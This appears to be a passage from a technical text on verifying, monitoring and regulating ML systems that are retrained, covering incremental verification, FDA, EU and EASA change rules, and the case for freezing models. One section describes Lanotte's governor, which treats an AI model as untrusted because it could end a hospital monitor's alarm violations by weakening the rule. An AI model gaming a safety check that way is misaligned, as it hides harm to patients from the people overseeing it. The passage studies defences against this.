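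Suppose retraining adds a small number c to the input of each neuron, so the output becomes ReLU(x + c) + ReLU(−x + c). Each neuron's output rises by at most c, so the maximum is at most 1 + 2c. What engineers can reuse depends on c:

- **Up to 0.25**, the old bound plus the change stays within 1.5, and no new search is necessary.
- **Between 0.25 and 0.5**, the property still holds but the old bound cannot show it. With c = 0.3, the bound is 1.6. A verifier can start from the old split at zero and split again at −0.3 and 0.3, which lowers the bound to 1.3.
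- **Above 0.5**, the property is false, since x = 1 gives an output of 1 + c.

Branch-and-bound proofs can have thousands of splits, so reusing splits from the old proof saves time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that keeps the splits that helped in the old proof and drops the rest. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

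These savings came from mild updates, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. A month of retraining on new data may change a network far more, and the old splits may then be a poor place to start. How much change is too much depends on the margin that the old proof left.

### When the monitor has to change too

A monitor may depend on the version of the system it was built for. After retraining, engineers have to rebuild the boxes of a box monitor and recalibrate a conformal margin. A hand-written rule about the system's behaviour still applies after retraining, but it may no longer suit the conditions the system operates in.

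Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, considers a hospital rule for alarms that sound when a patient's blood oxygen falls. Staff must record an intervention within a set time in at least 90% of cases. If staffing or sensors change, the monitor may start to report repeated violations. An AI model could propose a better rule, but a model free to rewrite the rule could also end the violations by weakening it.

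Lanotte's design treats the model as untrusted. The designer fixes which alarms always count, such as those the hospital's protocol classes as critical, and the response they always require. The model may change other triggers, add conditions on the response, or choose a time limit and success rate from a range the designer set in advance. Ordinary software, called the governor, rejects every other proposal.

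Protecting a rule's core wording is not enough, because staff can still fail the patients the rule was meant to protect. In a simulation with 30,000 alarms, about 10% of them critical, the model proposed extending the time limit from three units to eight. Staff met the new limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones, yet the proposal passed a test of the overall rate after 3,321 alarms.

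The governor therefore applies a stricter acceptance rule:

1. It selects one permitted proposal and fixes its wording.
2. It tries the proposal alongside the current rule and counts only alarms that sound after the selection, since the model chose the proposal to fit the earlier ones.
3. It calculates a lower bound on the success rate for all alarms, and another for critical alarms.
4. It activates the proposal once both bounds reach their required levels. Staff responses to earlier alarms still count under the rule in force when the alarm sounded.

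Each lower bound is the observed success rate minus √(ln(π²q²/(6δ)) / (2q)), where q is the number of completed alarms and δ is the accepted probability of error. Like the betting tests, this bound remains valid no matter how often the governor checks it. The governor also halves δ for each new revision, so the total probability of a wrong acceptance stays below a fixed limit no matter how many revisions there are.

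In the simulation, this rule never accepted the longer time limit. In another experiment, conditions worsened over time and the model kept proposing revisions. In 27 of 100 runs, the overall test used alone activated a revision while critical cases were below the required level. The stricter rule did so in none of the runs.

The extra protection requires a lot of evidence. With δ = 1.25% and a required rate of 90%, the governor needs 928 critical alarms even if staff respond to every one in time. If one alarm in 100 is critical, it must wait for about 92,800 alarms. When the true success rate for critical cases was 92%, which meets the requirement, the governor did not accept the proposal in any of 100 runs. It also tries only one proposal per version, so a proposal that never passes blocks all later ones.

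The acceptance rule also cannot establish whether a revision is wise. Suppose staff become slower but reliably meet a limit of eight units for every kind of alarm. The longer limit would pass both tests, although patients would wait longer. As Lanotte notes, a monitor cannot distinguish a harmless change in conditions from a real decline in safety. The designer therefore has to exclude unsafe time limits from the permitted range.

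### Actions with new names

Some updates change the log but not the requirement. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (Bernabei and Pugliese, 2026) gives the example of a system that must encrypt messages before sending them. Its monitor checks for an action called `Encryptor`. After an update, a new component called `CryptoEngine` does the encryption instead, so the monitor raises a false alarm at the first message.

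Bernabei and Pugliese propose matching actions by their neighbours. If `Encryptor` always came between `certify` and `send`, and `CryptoEngine` now appears there, the two probably do the same job. The method can treat an unfamiliar series of actions as a single block, so it also works when one action becomes several. Engineers can then rewrite the rule:

| What happened to the old action | What replaces it in the rule |
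|---|---|
| it has a new name | the new name |
| several alternatives replaced it | any one of the alternatives |
| a series of steps replaced it | the steps in order, one directly after another |
| it merged with other actions | the merged action, but only between the old action's neighbours |

The last row works only if the merged actions never shared the same neighbours. The rewritten formulas are also incorrect for some rules, and Bernabei and Pugliese present the matches as candidates for an engineer to consider.

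That caution is necessary because an action's neighbours show where it occurs, not what it does. If an update replaced encryption with compression at the same point, the method would match the two, and a monitor that adopted the match automatically would approve unencrypted messages. Comparing more neighbours on each side distinguishes more cases but would not help here. Bernabei and Pugliese have begun to implement the method but have not yet measured how often its matches are right.

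### What regulators permit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device obtain approval for future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes a plan with three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
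- a protocol for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new submission. If the maker releases a retrained model that fails its pass criteria, that departs from the plan, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

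The European Union's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

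These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow in August 2028. The amendment did not change obligations such as risk management and human oversight for the stand-alone systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gives the EU more time.

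According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. A hospital that retrains a model it bought could therefore become responsible for the assessment.

European aviation is stricter. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed afterwards, but not models that learn in flight. Retraining a model counts as a change to the aircraft's approved design. A qualified design organisation may approve minor changes itself, but EASA must approve major ones.

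The three approaches treat a model retrained monthly for the same purpose as follows:

| Rules | Can a new version enter service without a new approval? | What would require one? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | yes, if it follows an authorised plan and meets the pass criteria | a significant change outside the plan |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | yes, if the provider fixed and documented the changes at the first assessment | an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
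| European aviation | no, each version is a design change | every new version, with the process depending on the size of the change |

All three become harder to apply when the change comes from another company. A medical device may use a language model whose developer updates it without consulting the device's maker. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks for advice on such products and sets no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorisation before each change. The FDA paper also asks how a maker should detect that the underlying model has changed. RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting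 advice.

### Should a system stay frozen between approvals?

The argument for freezing a system is that the evidence used to approve it still applies. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* explains that civil aviation engineers trace every design step to a requirement and repeat their safety analyses whenever the system changes. They also rely on the system behaving predictably at certification. Goodloe, the paper's author, calls the industry's safety record exemplary.

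That record is strong evidence for the discipline, but it comes almost entirely from conventional software and does not show that a frozen neural network remains safe when its surroundings change. Some supporters of freezing have also not treated it as a permanent principle. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, considers only learning that ends before the system enters service, and describes this restriction as a reasonable first step.

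Opponents reply that a frozen model also gets worse. Vela, Sharp and colleagues, in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), trained standard models on 32 datasets from four industries and found that quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Google Flu Trends, discussed earlier, overestimated flu for most of two years. A monitor's rule can also become outdated, as in Lanotte's hospital.

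But evidence that old models decline does not show that new ones are safe. A model whose warnings have changed the records can learn false patterns when retrained on them, as in the earlier hospital example, and an update can cause negative flips even when the data are sound. The evidence therefore supports updating models more strongly than it supports letting them learn without a check before release. A team can freeze each version, test the next one separately, and replace the old version only if the new one passes. This keeps most of the benefit of freezing, provided the new version is approved before the old one becomes dangerous.

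### Approving the procedure instead of the model

A regulator that approves a change procedure accepts models that nobody has built yet. The procedure must therefore reject bad versions without a new expert judgement each time. That requires firm limits on what may change, pass criteria for the groups most at risk as well as for average performance, and a ban on loosening those criteria after seeing a result.

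Repeated approval also requires more test data than a single approval. Suppose each monthly test has a 5% chance of passing a model that is too unreliable. If all twelve models in a year were that bad and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. To keep the yearly risk below 5%, each test can have only about a 0.42% chance of passing a bad model. Each monthly test then needs about 1,830 test cases without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.3%, instead of the 1,000 in the earlier example.

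The test cases should be new each month. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 1,830 cases, the result shows only that the model handles those cases. Twelve new sets would take about 22,000 labelled cases a year, and more if each group of patients needs its own bound.

Tests before release will still miss some faults. The company can first run the new model alongside the old one without showing nurses the new model's warnings, then release it to a few hospitals and keep the old version ready. The procedure should state which results in service trigger a return to the old version and who may order it. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA's discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This makes sense only if the monitoring can detect harm quickly enough to limit it.

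The speed of feedback also limits how often a model should change. A hospital may learn within days whether a warning was right, but the bank in the earlier example waits 12 months for loan results. If it released a new model every month, it could not test each model on that model's own loans before releasing the next.
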